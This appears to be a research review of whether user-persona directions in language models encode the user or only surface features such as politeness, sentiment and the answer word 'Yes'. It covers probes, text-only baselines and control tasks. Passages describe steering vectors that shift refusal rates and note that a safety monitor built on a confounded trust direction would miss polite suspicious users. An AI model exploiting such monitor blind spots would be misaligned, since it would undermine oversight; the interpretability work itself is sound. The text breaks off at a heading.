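# Do user-persona directions in language models encode the user, or sentiment, politeness and prompt style?

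## What a user-persona direction is and how tone gets into it

A user-persona direction is a vector that researchers build inside a language model to separate two kinds of user, such as trusted and suspicious users, or experts and beginners. A chatbot's reply can depend on whom it is answering. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines the "user model" as the set of inferences a language model makes about the user during their interaction. A user persona is a set of these inferred attributes, such as age, occupation, intentions and level of knowledge. It is separate from the character the model itself plays, which much of the literature also calls a persona.

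Researchers are actively studying these inferences. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026), for example, covers both reading 13 user attributes from the internal states of three open-weight models and intervening on those states. Researchers usually build a persona direction from two sets of prompts, one for each kind of user. Someone writing messages from a trusted user and from a suspicious one will probably make the trusted user's messages warmer. The resulting vector may then represent warmth, politeness or message length instead of the kind of user.

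### Activations, probes and steering

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each of the model's layers in turn adds an update to that list. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and its values at a given layer and token are the model's activations at that point. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, has 28 layers and 3,072 numbers per token. The activations for one token at one layer are therefore a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space.

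The simplest way to compute such an arrow is to take a difference in means. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, used this method to build a direction for the user's expertise. They wrote a set of expert sentences, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and a set of novice ones, such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". They averaged a model's activations within each set and subtracted the novice average from the expert average. To score a new message, they scaled the arrow to length 1 and took its dot product with the activation at the message's last token, which measures how far the activation extends along the arrow.

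*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes one method that subtracts the activations for one prompt from those for another, and a second, contrastive activation addition, that averages these differences over many pairs. Averaging the differences gives the same vector as subtracting the averages, so pairing helps only because paired prompts usually share a topic or template, and whatever they share cancels.

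A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a label, such as "expert", from activations. A linear probe's weights also form a direction. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and -1 when they are opposite.

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs, and measuring how the output changes. Fuentes and Mueller raised the reading level of replies by adding their expertise direction and lowered it by subtracting the direction. Another common measure is the refusal rate, the share of a fixed set of requests that the model declines. *Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) compares this rate across apparent users.

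### Sentiment, politeness, formality and length

Surface features are properties of how a message is written, regardless of who wrote it. Four come up often with persona prompts.

| Feature | What it describes | One message | Its counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | How positive or negative the text is | "I love the new update. Where is dark mode?" | "I hate the new update. Where is dark mode?" |
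| Politeness | How considerate the request sounds | "Could you please tell me which form I need?" | "Tell me which form I need." |
| Formality | How formal or casual the wording is | "I am unable to open the attachment. What should I do?" | "can't get this attachment open, what do i do" |
| Length | How much text there is | "How long should I boil an egg?" | "I bought some eggs this morning and want one for breakfast. How long should I boil an egg?" |

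Politeness is the hardest of these to define. The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson distinguished two kinds in a theory summarised in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025). Positive politeness affirms the listener through compliments or interest, and negative politeness makes a request less of an imposition through hedging and indirectness. A scoring guide in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) rates a request by how it would sound to a typical recipient, whatever the writer intended. Thanks, apologies and greetings raise the score, while direct commands, "you must" and a complaining tone lower it. Because a complaining tone counts against politeness, politeness and sentiment overlap by definition. The word "please" softens a request in the middle of a sentence but can sharpen a command at the start of one.

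The features also occur together in practice. The polite message in the table is three words longer than the blunt one. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) had GPT-4 rewrite workplace prompts to add or remove hedges, tag questions ("isn't it?"), words like "we" and "our", and expressive adjectives. The two versions differed by 15 points on a standard formality score, which compares noun-like with verb-like constructions, and politeness markers were 7 to 60 times as frequent in one version as in the other. Length also tends to vary with tone. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports that, in a dataset of replies graded from cold to warm, the warmest version was longer than the coldest in 79.5% of cases and averaged 7.7 words longer over the whole set.

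### The algebra of the confound

A confound is a feature that varies with the persona in the training prompts and could explain the result instead. For example, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026), an age direction for image generation was computed from data in which most of the old people were men. It changed the apparent gender of the person in the picture along with the age, because the difference between the averages included gender as well as age.

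The same thing happens with trust and politeness. Suppose that a message's activation is a simple sum:

activation = baseline + s·**p** + t·**q** + noise

Here **p** is the persona vector, which the model adds for a trusted user, and **q** is the politeness vector, which it adds for a polite message. The switch s is 1 for a trusted user and 0 for a suspicious one; t is 1 for a polite message and 0 for a blunt one. Averaging over many prompts shrinks the noise towards zero. Subtracting one average from the other cancels the baseline and leaves

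direction = **p** + (gap in politeness)·**q**

where the gap is the polite share of the trusted prompts minus the polite share of the suspicious prompts. Writing more prompts in the same manner does not help, because the gap stays where it was.

This effect can be large. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of the trusted-user prompts are polite and 20% of the suspicious-user prompts are, a gap of 0.7. Suppose also that the persona vector **p** has length 1, the politeness vector **q** has length 3, and the two are at right angles. Politeness could plausibly have the longer vector, since it is visible in the wording while trust takes some inference. The politeness part of the direction then has length 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, and the persona part has length 1. By Pythagoras, the direction's squared length is 1 + 4.41 = 5.41, and politeness makes up 4.41 of that, or about 82%.

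The table gives each kind of message's score along this direction, leaving out baseline and noise. The last column gives the scores along a direction built from two sets of prompts matched for politeness.

| Message | Score, politeness gap of 0.7 | Score, no politeness gap |
|---|---|---|
| Polite, trusted user | 3.14 | 1 |
| Polite, suspicious user | 2.71 | 0 |
| Blunt, trusted user | 0.43 | 1 |
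| Blunt, suspicious user | 0 | 0 |

A polite suspicious user scores far higher on this direction than a blunt trusted one. The usual test, accuracy on new prompts, would not reveal this. With a cut-off halfway between the two groups' average scores, the direction correctly sorts 90% of the trusted prompts and 80% of the suspicious ones, or 85% overall if the sets are equally large. It does so by separating polite prompts from blunt ones. In a crossed design, where each kind of user is polite half the time, the same cut-off is 50% accurate, which is chance level.

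If the two sets are equally polite, whether both are 90% polite or both 20%, the gap is zero, the **q** term drops out, and the direction is **p** alone. The match doesn't have to be perfect, but it has to be close because the politeness vector is so long. With a gap of 0.05, politeness accounts for about 2% of the direction's squared length. Once the gap passes one ninth, or about 11 percentage points, the polite suspicious user again scores higher than the blunt trusted one.

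The mechanism also shows up in real models. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) planted a confound by skewing the examples for ten concepts from a steering benchmark, so that about 90% came from one cluster of topics. They then computed a direction as the concept's average activation minus the average over all the concepts. Its cosine similarity with the topic direction reached 0.849, compared with 0.90 for politeness in the invented example above. The steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale that runs to 2, and recovered to 0.583 when they projected out the topic direction (removed the part of the vector that lay along it). The experiment shows that a skew in the prompts can pass almost entirely into the vector, but it was a toy experiment with topic as the confound, so it is only weak evidence of how much politeness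 a typical persona direction contains.

Real activations may not add up as the formula assumes. Politeness might have a larger effect when the user is already suspect, in which case no single **q** exists. The persona and politeness vectors might also overlap. Matched prompts would still give **p**, but projecting out **q** would also remove part of **p**. Sentiment, formality and length each add their own vector and gap. Researchers can balance only the features they have thought of, and Xenos and colleagues warn that implicit imbalances can remain even in a deliberately balanced dataset.

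### Wording, user or reply

A direction that separates trusted from suspicious prompts could encode the wording of the message, the user the model infers from that wording, or the reply the model is about to give. These are correlated in ordinary prompts, because courteous wording suggests a well-meaning user, and a well-meaning user gets a fuller answer. Research on related problems provides some evidence for each possibility.

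Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions that separate prompts announcing a test from prompts resembling everyday use. Noël wrote six framings of each kind and wrapped identical task text in them. Two directions from the same pair of framings, computed on different halves of the tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had a similarity of only 0.3749, although they were supposed to capture the same concept. So most of each direction came from the phrasing, but 27.3% of the variance in the directions was common to all the framings. These directions concerned evaluation rather than the user, but they were also computed as differences in means.

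A case closer to user personas comes from research on recommendation systems. In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026), written profiles of users formed well-separated groups in a model's activations. These groups followed the vocabulary of the profiles, though they could easily have been mistaken for groups of people with similar tastes. A probe for the genre that users actually reviewed most reached an accuracy of 0.449, below the 0.530 achieved by always guessing the most common genre.

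**The inferred user.** Fuentes and Mueller added the sentence "For reference, I am a …" to professional questions and changed only the profession. For nearly all professions, the expertise score was higher when the profession fitted the question. Tone can hardly explain this, since the template did not change. A weaker alternative explanation is that the score might respond to coherence, since a text is also more coherent when the question and profession come from the same field.

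If a model helps the trusted users in the training prompts and refuses the suspicious ones, a persona direction may encode the coming refusal rather than the user. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) reports a similar problem in a small model that answered "entailment" to every logic problem, even when the right answer was "contradiction". Yuan and Vlachos subtracted the average activation on the model's failures from the average on its successes, and adding the resulting vector appeared to repair the model's reasoning. But the vector was a direction for an answer. On problems the model had already been solving 99.6% of the time, it cut accuracy to 40.4% by forcing false answers of "contradiction".

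Where in the conversation a researcher intervenes also matters. In *TrustMI*, Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) paired each user message with two helpful replies, one trusting and one distrusting. In one pair, a user asks for the command that overwrites a shared code repository and mentions having already told the other volunteers to delete their copies. The trusting reply gives the plain command, and the distrusting reply gives a version that first checks for other people's new work. From such pairs they trained one set of steering vectors to act on the user's message and another to act on the reply. The two sets had similar effects on behaviour in all six models, but the cosine similarity between them was low, ranging from -0.059 to 0.165. This is consistent with the idea that the model represents the user separately from preparing its reply, but doesn't prove it, because training can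 find quite different vectors with the same effect. Lasnier and colleagues also caution that their vectors may have captured correlated features of the replies, such as doubt or sycophancy.

### When tone is evidence about the user

Experts write differently from beginners. They use technical terms and leave out what they consider obvious, and a model that infers expertise from these features is doing what a human reader would do. Such a feature is a cue, which means the model uses it to infer the persona, and responding to it is part of representing the user. Even a tag question carries a little information about the writer, since Van Koevering and Field cite empirical studies in which women used tag questions at roughly twice the rate of men. Politeness may also be a cue, so a persona score that rises with politeness isn't necessarily spurious.

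The difference between a cue and a confound lies in the route. A cue changes the score by changing what the model infers about the user. A confound changes the score directly, even when the inference stays the same. Politeness can do both at once, and the formula has room for this:

activation = baseline + (s + c·t)·**p** + t·**q** + noise

Now s stands for the other evidence that the user is trusted, and c for how much trust the model infers from politeness alone. The difference in means becomes (1 + c·gap)·**p** + gap·**q**. Matching the prompts for politeness sets the gap to zero and again leaves **p** intact. A polite message still scores higher by c along **p**, as it should. A good persona direction may well respond to politeness, but it should not do so when the user's identity is already settled.

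A probe's high accuracy doesn't show which of the three readings is correct. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) illustrates the general problem with grammar. Many words occur almost exclusively as one part of speech, so a probe for parts of speech may be detecting the words instead. For this reason, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing any probe score with a floor, the score that simple inputs reach by themselves. For user attributes, the floor is a text-only baseline, the score of a classifier given the words of the prompt but not the model's activations. A high floor weakens the evidence from the probe, but it doesn't show that the language model has no representation of the user, because the cues available to the classifier are also available to the language model.

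Other observations separate the readings better, because each reading predicts a different result.

| Observation | If the direction encodes wording | If it encodes the inferred user | If it encodes the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user whose role is stated outright writes politely, then bluntly | Score follows the tone | Score changes little | Score changes only if the reply does |
| Tone stays the same and one fact about the user changes | Score changes little | Score changes | Score changes only if the reply does |
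| The question gets the same answer whoever asks | Score still follows the tone | Score still separates the users | Separation disappears |
| New prompts express the same persona in other words | New direction points elsewhere | New direction is close to the old one | New direction is close if the replies are alike |

None of these is decisive alone. For instance, a stated role may not settle what the model infers about the user, so tone can remain relevant even if the direction encodes the inferred user. A direction can also be a mixture, as in the invented example, where the persona accounted for 18% of the squared length.

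This matters in practice because some tools present such scores as the model's view of the user, like the dashboard in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024). Fuentes and Mueller argue that fairness audits should include internal measurements as well as behaviour. If an expertise direction partly measures formality, such an audit could report that a model underrates the competence of a group whose members simply write more casually. A safety monitor that relied on the trust direction from the invented example would flag the blunt trusted users and miss every polite suspicious user.

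## Predicting the user's attributes from the words alone

In 2024, Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that showed people what the chatbot Llama-2-Chat-13B had apparently inferred about their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. It relied on linear probes with accuracies of up to 0.98. In 2026, Garg trained a classifier on only the words of the same conversations, and it did about as well as the probes.

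### The dashboard study

To train such a probe, researchers need conversations in which they know the user's attributes. Chen and colleagues had two language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, role-play users with a given attribute and prompted them to make the attribute show in the conversation. The released data contain 2,900 to 4,500 conversations per attribute.

Chen and colleagues used two kinds of probe. Reading probes use the activation after an added prompt that asks the model about the user, while control probes use the activation at the end of the user's message, before any such prompt. The reading probes reached accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98 and the control probes 0.91 to 0.96, but the control probes' directions worked better for steering. A probe's classification accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well its direction steers.

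Chen and colleagues checked for confounds by having GPT-4 search the conversations for hidden correlations, but only between user attributes. This check would reveal whether the older users were mostly wealthy, but not whether they were mostly polite. The researchers also found that the probes were more accurate in deeper layers, and took this as a sign that the probes relied on more than the text, presumably because the words are already available in the earliest layers.

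### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A text-only baseline is easy to build. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a common method, which it applies to safe and unsafe prompts. A weighting called TF-IDF turns each prompt into a list of numbers, one for every word in the vocabulary. Each number is how often the word occurs in the prompt, scaled down for words that appear in most prompts and up for rare ones. A logistic regression then learns one weight per word and predicts the label from the weighted sum. This is the same kind of classifier as a linear probe, with word counts in place of activations. Many baselines also count short sequences of words or characters, called n-grams, which capture phrases, spelling and punctuation.

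A model computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain anything about the user that the text lacks. A probe, which is a classifier trained on those activations, can still beat a word-count baseline because the model has already processed the words using knowledge from its training. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word counts scored 0.83 at recognising sentiment and a probe scored 0.97, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Word counts handle sarcasm and negation badly. For example, "not bad" is praise but contains the word "bad".

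Garg turns this comparison into a scale. The floor is the best possible prediction from a restricted part of the input, such as its surface wording, the ceiling is the best from the full input, and the headroom is the gap between them. For a numerical target, the floor is the share of the target's variance that the restricted input accounts for:

floor = 1 − (average variance left once the restricted input is known) / (total variance)

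The ceiling has the same formula with the full input. A probe's normalised score is the share of the headroom it recovers:

normalised score = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A score of 0 means the probe does no better than the floor, and 1 means it reaches the ceiling. Published probes for the locations of places around the world are an example of a strong result. The spelling of the names alone explains 0.61 of the variance, and the probe on Llama-2-70B explains 0.91. With a ceiling of 1, the normalised score is (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or 0.77.

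In practice, both the ceiling and the floor are estimates. For published probes, Garg sets the ceiling to 1, the highest possible value, which can only lower a positive score. The floor may be too low, and the score therefore too high, because a better text classifier might raise the floor.

### The floors for user attributes

Garg represented the dashboard's conversations with TF-IDF weights for single words, word pairs and sequences of two to four characters, and held out a fifth of the conversations for testing. Because the attributes are categories, the measure here is accuracy rather than the share of variance.

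| Attribute | Most common class | Words alone (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe scores within the floor's interval, and every control probe scores below the floor's point estimate. The floor barely changed when the classifier was given only the user's turns (0.91 to 0.98), so the cues are in what the role-played user writes.

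The normalised scores are not much use here because the headroom is so small, at most 0.08, for gender. The reading probe appears to recover about a quarter of that, with a score of (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.25, or 0.27 from the unrounded accuracies. But the score would be 0.45 if the true floor were at the bottom of its interval, and 0 if it were at the top. For age, the headroom is only 0.02, so one percentage point of probe accuracy moves the score by 0.5, compared with less than 0.03 for the world locations. Garg therefore relies on the raw accuracies for user attributes.

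*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats a floor, which is the higher of the scores from a text classifier and from always guessing the most common class. The reading probe for education fails this test. The probe for age passes by only about 0.2 points before rounding, and those for gender and socioeconomic status pass by one or two points. All three margins are within the uncertainty of the floor.

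A high baseline from a text classifier doesn't show that the probes learned tone, because the classifier can pick up "my grandchildren" as easily as an old-fashioned greeting. A mention of grandchildren is good evidence of age, and it raises the baseline just as the greeting does. When the choice of baseline is open, Garg recommends a nested series, each using more of the input than the one before. For user attributes, the series could start with length alone, then add politeness markers, and then all the words. The published baselines use the full wording, so they don't show how much of the accuracy comes from style.

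The text classifier's task was not hard, because the role-playing models were instructed to make the attribute visible. Garg concludes that the accuracies can't show whether Llama-2-Chat represents its user, and that a real test would need conversations whose wording does not reveal the attribute.

Such conversations may be hard to find, because ordinary writing also reveals attributes of its author. In *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025), a text-only classifier correctly identified the gender of 89.3% of 3,084 Reddit users in the PANDORA dataset. Chen and colleagues also tested their probes on PANDORA, but the accuracies aren't directly comparable because the amount of text per user may differ.

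Text classifiers also come close to matching some other probes. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared probes for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) with a text classifier. The classifier scored within 0.01 to 0.03 of the probe for Gemma, on the same 0.5-to-1 scale as before, and within 0.03 to 0.08 for Llama. When *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* filtered out the text that gave the behaviour away, probe performance fell by 8 to 38 points. But in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a word-based classifier trained on synthetic conversations did significantly worse than the probe on new datasets.

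### Conversations from a different generator

New data are a harder test for a text classifier because the phrases it learned to rely on may not recur. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on conversations written by Llama-2-Chat, the floor fell to between 0.76 and 0.90. Garg infers that the classifier had relied partly on the generating model's style rather than on the attribute.

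Language models have recognisable styles. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier that identified with 97.1% accuracy which of five chatbots had written a text. Much of the difference was in word choice. The patterns persisted after another model rewrote, translated or summarised the text, so having a single model paraphrase all the prompts may not remove them.

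A persona probe can pick up a generator's style in two ways. If one generator wrote most of the conversations for one kind of user, its habits predict the label directly, as politeness does when the trusted prompts are more polite. If it wrote the same number for each kind of user, it may still have its own stereotype of how a child or a wealthy person writes, which the probe can learn. The transfer test mainly checks for stereotypes, because GPT-3.5 wrote all the training conversations and its general habits could not distinguish one user from another.

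| Attribute | Trained and tested on GPT-3.5 | Trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat | Trained on GPT-3.5, tested on Llama-2-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

(Education is missing because the released data include no Llama-2-Chat conversations for it.)

The middle column suggests that style explains less of the drop than it first appears to. For gender, a classifier trained on Llama-2-Chat's own conversations scored only 0.77, so these conversations are harder to classify, and switching generators barely lowered the score. Switching lowered it by about 0.05 for age and 0.07 for socioeconomic status. These estimates are rough, since the classifiers had different training sets and the intervals for age overlap slightly.

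Garg does not report the most important number, the probes' accuracy on the same transfer. The text classifier leaves headroom of 0.10 to 0.24 here, enough for a probe to do measurably better. If probes trained on GPT-3.5 conversations still reached 0.95 on Llama-2-Chat's, they would be picking up something about the user that simple word patterns miss. If their accuracy fell along with the text classifier's, they would probably be relying on the same cues.

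Other probes have had mixed results on data unlike their training data. Published truth probes trained on true and false comparisons of numbers reached 0.97 on Spanish–English translations, while a text classifier trained on the same comparisons was at chance (0.49). But *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports that probes for a writer's language proficiency did not carry over from one collection of learners' essays to another.

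### Accuracy that rises with depth

The argument from depth is weaker than it looks, because accuracy has to rise with depth at first even if the probe detects only wording. A reading probe uses the activation at the last token of a fixed prompt, and that token is the same in every conversation. Before the first layer, the activation there is identical for all users, so any probe must be at chance. Information about the conversation can reach that token only through attention, which lets the activation at one token draw on those at earlier tokens. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) makes this point about questions that follow a text.

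Van Koevering and Field trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to tell whether a prompt had hedges and tag questions added. Accuracy rose from chance at layer 0 to 0.962 at layer 1 and peaked at 0.988 at layer 5. They also added an instruction to sign off with a man's or a woman's name, and a probe for the name's gender peaked at the same layer, at 0.717, so depth didn't distinguish a feature of the wording from a hint about the user. These probes used activations averaged over all tokens, so the information did not have to reach the end of the prompt first. It would not be surprising if accuracy rose more slowly across layers in the dashboard's probes.

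Accuracy that kept climbing past the text-only baseline, which doesn't vary by layer, would have supported the argument. The published accuracies rise only to about that baseline. The deeper layers may still contain a more abstract picture of the user, but these accuracies aren't evidence that they do.

Even a probe that clearly beat the floor would not show whether the model uses the information. Laubrock asked models whether a German text was written by a human or an AI. Probes and n-gram classifiers both separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and often ranked them the wrong way round.

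### Conditional probing and control tasks

Comparing a probe with a text classifier can be unfair to the probe. If a model's activations contained only the things about a user that the words don't readily reveal, the probe would score below the floor even though what it found was new. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, therefore train one probe on the baseline's features alone and another on those features together with the activations, and measure what the activations add by the difference in performance. For the dashboard's conversations that gain could be at most 0.02 to 0.08 in accuracy, so conditional probing doesn't solve the problem of limited headroom. The gain can also shrink because the data changed. In small models trained to combine the results of several studies, Garg found that the gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31 on a new kind of data, but the headroom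 had fallen from 0.62 to 0.33, and the share of it recovered stayed at 0.95.

Control tasks test for a different problem, that the probe has memorised its training examples. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed only by memorising. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random one. For parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Selectivity and accuracy could also rank layers differently. The second layer of ELMo, an older language model, was 0.6 points less accurate than the first but 5.4 points more selective. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the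 assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone, after its own method was the least selective on this measure but the most selective on others.

A persona probe could pass this kind of control and still rely on politeness, because politeness is a regular pattern that the probe can learn without memorising. The control has to target the suspected confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this for position in a chain of reasoning, by shuffling the real labels only among activations from the same position. A probe that relied on position alone would have done just as well on the shuffled labels, but all 50 probes did better on the real ones. A similar control for politeness would shuffle the labels "trusted" and "suspicious" among equally polite messages.

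## Comparing persona directions with each other and with surface features

Measuring a persona direction's cosine similarity with other directions can also reveal what it contains. If a direction for altruistic users closely matches one for some unrelated kind of user, the two probably share something that came from the prompts. Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared many persona directions this way in 2024 and found a clear sign of a confound, which was the word "Yes" rather than the user's tone.

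### Personas built from yes-or-no questions

Ghandeharioun and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-2-Chat-13B, which was also used in the dashboard study. They chose four pro-social user personas (curious, altruistic, power-avoidant and law-abiding) and an anti-social opposite for each (close-minded, selfish, power-seeking and unlawful). As a baseline, they added a user who prefers coffee to tea, since this preference should not affect how a model treats anyone.

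For each persona, another language model wrote about 100 first-person statements, such as "I value intellectual integrity" for the curious user. It then turned each statement into a question with the choices "Yes" and "No", lettered A and B. For example, "I look for evidence to support my beliefs" became "Do I look for evidence to support my beliefs?" Each question appeared once with the answer that fits the persona and once with the other answer. The persona vector is the average difference between the activations for these two versions. Ghandeharioun and colleagues randomised which letter stood for "Yes", so the effect of the letters averages out.

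This design rules out most of the usual surface confounds, because both prompts in a pair contain the same question and are therefore equally polite, formal and long. But the answer that fits the persona was meant to be "Yes" in every case, so each vector contains the difference between "Yes" and "No" as well as any difference between users.

When Ghandeharioun and colleagues steered with these vectors, the model generally refused fewer harmful requests if the vector made the user seem pro-social and more if it made the user seem anti-social. The coffee vector had only a small effect on Llama 2. In a preliminary test on Google's Gemma 7B, however, the response rate differed by 20 percentage points between adding and subtracting the coffee vector, a larger difference than for eight of the ten behavioural personas tested. A large effect on refusal is therefore poor evidence that a vector represents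 the user's character.

### The checkerboard

Adding the altruistic vector should do much the same as subtracting the selfish one. In fact the anti-social vectors changed refusal far more, in both directions, than the pro-social ones did. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that language models may represent opposite concepts asymmetrically. The answer word could also explain it. Call the meaning part of the altruistic vector **m** and the form part, the difference between "Yes" and "No", **f**. Then

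altruistic = **m** + **f**

selfish = −**m** + **f**

because the meaning reverses while the fitting answer is still "Yes". Subtracting the selfish vector adds **m** − **f**. If **m** makes the model refuse less and **f** makes it refuse more, they partly cancel in the altruistic vector and reinforce each other in the selfish one. The coffee vector doesn't fit this explanation well, since it also contains **f** and adding it did not make Llama 2 refuse more.

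The cosines show the effect of the answer word more directly. Ghandeharioun and colleagues reversed the anti-social vectors, so that all eight pointed towards a pro-social user, and ordered them so that "Yes" and "No" vectors alternated. The grid of similarities looked like a checkerboard, which it would not if only meaning mattered. The formula predicts this pattern, because the dot product for two personas with meanings **m₁** and **m₂** is **m₁**·**m₂** + f² when the answer words match and **m₁**·**m₂** − f² when they differ, where f is the length of the answer-word vector **f**. The pattern was present in early layers, strongest in the middle ones and slightly weaker towards the end. "Yes" vectors also resembled each other more than "No" vectors did, which the formula does not predict because it treats the two words alike.

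Ghandeharioun and colleagues then compared only the vectors for which "Yes" fits the persona. These vectors formed no groups in early layers. The pro-social and anti-social vectors began to separate in the middle layers and formed two distinct clusters by the later layers. A shared **f** makes all these vectors more similar but can't by itself split them into two groups, so the clusters must come from **m**. This is the study's best geometric evidence that the vectors contain more than the answer word.

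### How much of a vector is form

The cosine between two vectors with opposite meanings gives a rough estimate of how much of each is form. If **m** and **f** are at right angles, the dot product of **m** + **f** and −**m** + **f** is f² − m², and each vector has squared length f² + m². So

cosine = (f² − m²) / (f² + m²)

and the share of form in the squared length is (1 + cosine) / 2.

| Cosine between opposite vectors | Share of form | Share of meaning |
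|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 100% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 5% |

Pure opposites would have a cosine of −1, so a cosine of 0 here means that half of each vector is form, although it would normally suggest that the two vectors are unrelated.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues built vectors for refusing and for fulfilling a request, using the same kind of question for both. The cosine between the vectors was very high in the early layers, fell to a minimum of roughly 0.4, judging by the plotted curve, and then rose again. The researchers attribute the later rise to the "Yes" that both vectors share. If the vectors share only form and are otherwise opposite, form would make up about 70% of their squared length even at the minimum.

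The 70% figure depends on the two meanings being equal and opposite, which may not be true. In the paper's example, the refusal statement "You do not see it fit to respond" becomes the question "Do you see it fit to respond?" This drops the negation, so "Yes" means willingness to respond. If many of the refusal questions changed in this way, the refusal vector would contain some fulfilment, and a smaller contribution from form would produce the same cosine.

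### Does "Yes" inflate the similarity to refusal?

In the middle layer that Ghandeharioun and colleagues examined, the selfish vector had a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the refusal vector, the power-seeking vector 0.76 and the unlawful vector 0.74. The mean was 0.59. They take this as evidence that geometry predicts a persona's effect on refusal, since the vectors closest to the refusal vector tended to affect refusal most.

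All these vectors contain "Yes", however. If form makes up the same share of each one, then

cosine = share of form + (share of meaning) × (cosine between the meanings)

so even vectors with unrelated meanings would have a cosine equal to the share of form. The table solves for the cosine between the meanings under two assumed shares.

| Vector compared with refusal | Measured cosine | Between meanings, if 50% is form | Between meanings, if 70% is form |
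|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Power-seeking | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Unlawful | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Mean | 0.59 | 0.18 | −0.37 |

The selfish vector remains fairly similar to refusal in both cases, but most of the unlawful vector's similarity could come from the answer word. If the mean covers equal numbers of pro-social and anti-social personas, their meanings should roughly cancel, and 0.59 would be an estimate of how much of the similarity comes from form. A constant contribution from form doesn't change how the vectors rank, so the cosines may still predict which personas affect refusal most, even though their size exaggerates how closely the concepts are related.

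The answer word also affected results in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). In its persona datasets, which are about the model's own traits, every answer is "Yes" or "No", and how well a vector steered the model depended on which word stood for the trait. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors for the same behaviour from seven types of prompt. The vectors often pointed in different directions, but no prompt type was clearly best.

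The shared "Yes" also weakens a check of whether the vectors changed what the model inferred about the user. Ghandeharioun and colleagues asked Llama 2 to judge whether the user had a given trait. Adding that trait's vector generally made "true" more likely relative to "false", but a vector containing "Yes" might do so for any trait. A better test would add the selfish vector and see whether the model became less likely to call the user altruistic.

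Subtracting the selfish vector from the altruistic one removes the answer word's contribution, **f**, and leaves 2**m**. It doesn't remove sentiment, because altruistic, curious and law-abiding are compliments and selfish, close-minded and unlawful are criticisms. The two clusters could therefore reflect kinds of user or just positive and negative sentiment. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also found that the model more readily ascribed "good" rather than "bad" motives to the user when they subtracted the selfish vector than when they added it. Either a direction for the user's character or one for positive sentiment would produce this result.

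The same question applies to vectors for a model's own character. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.751 between its vectors for "calm" and "dependable" and −0.714 between those for "calm" and "careless", and attributes both to linguistic patterns and cultural stereotypes. Sentiment would also explain both values, because "calm" and "dependable" are positive words and "careless" is negative. It would not explain the cosine of 0.635 between "outgoing" and "careless", so stereotypes probably play some part.

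### Directions for sentiment and formality

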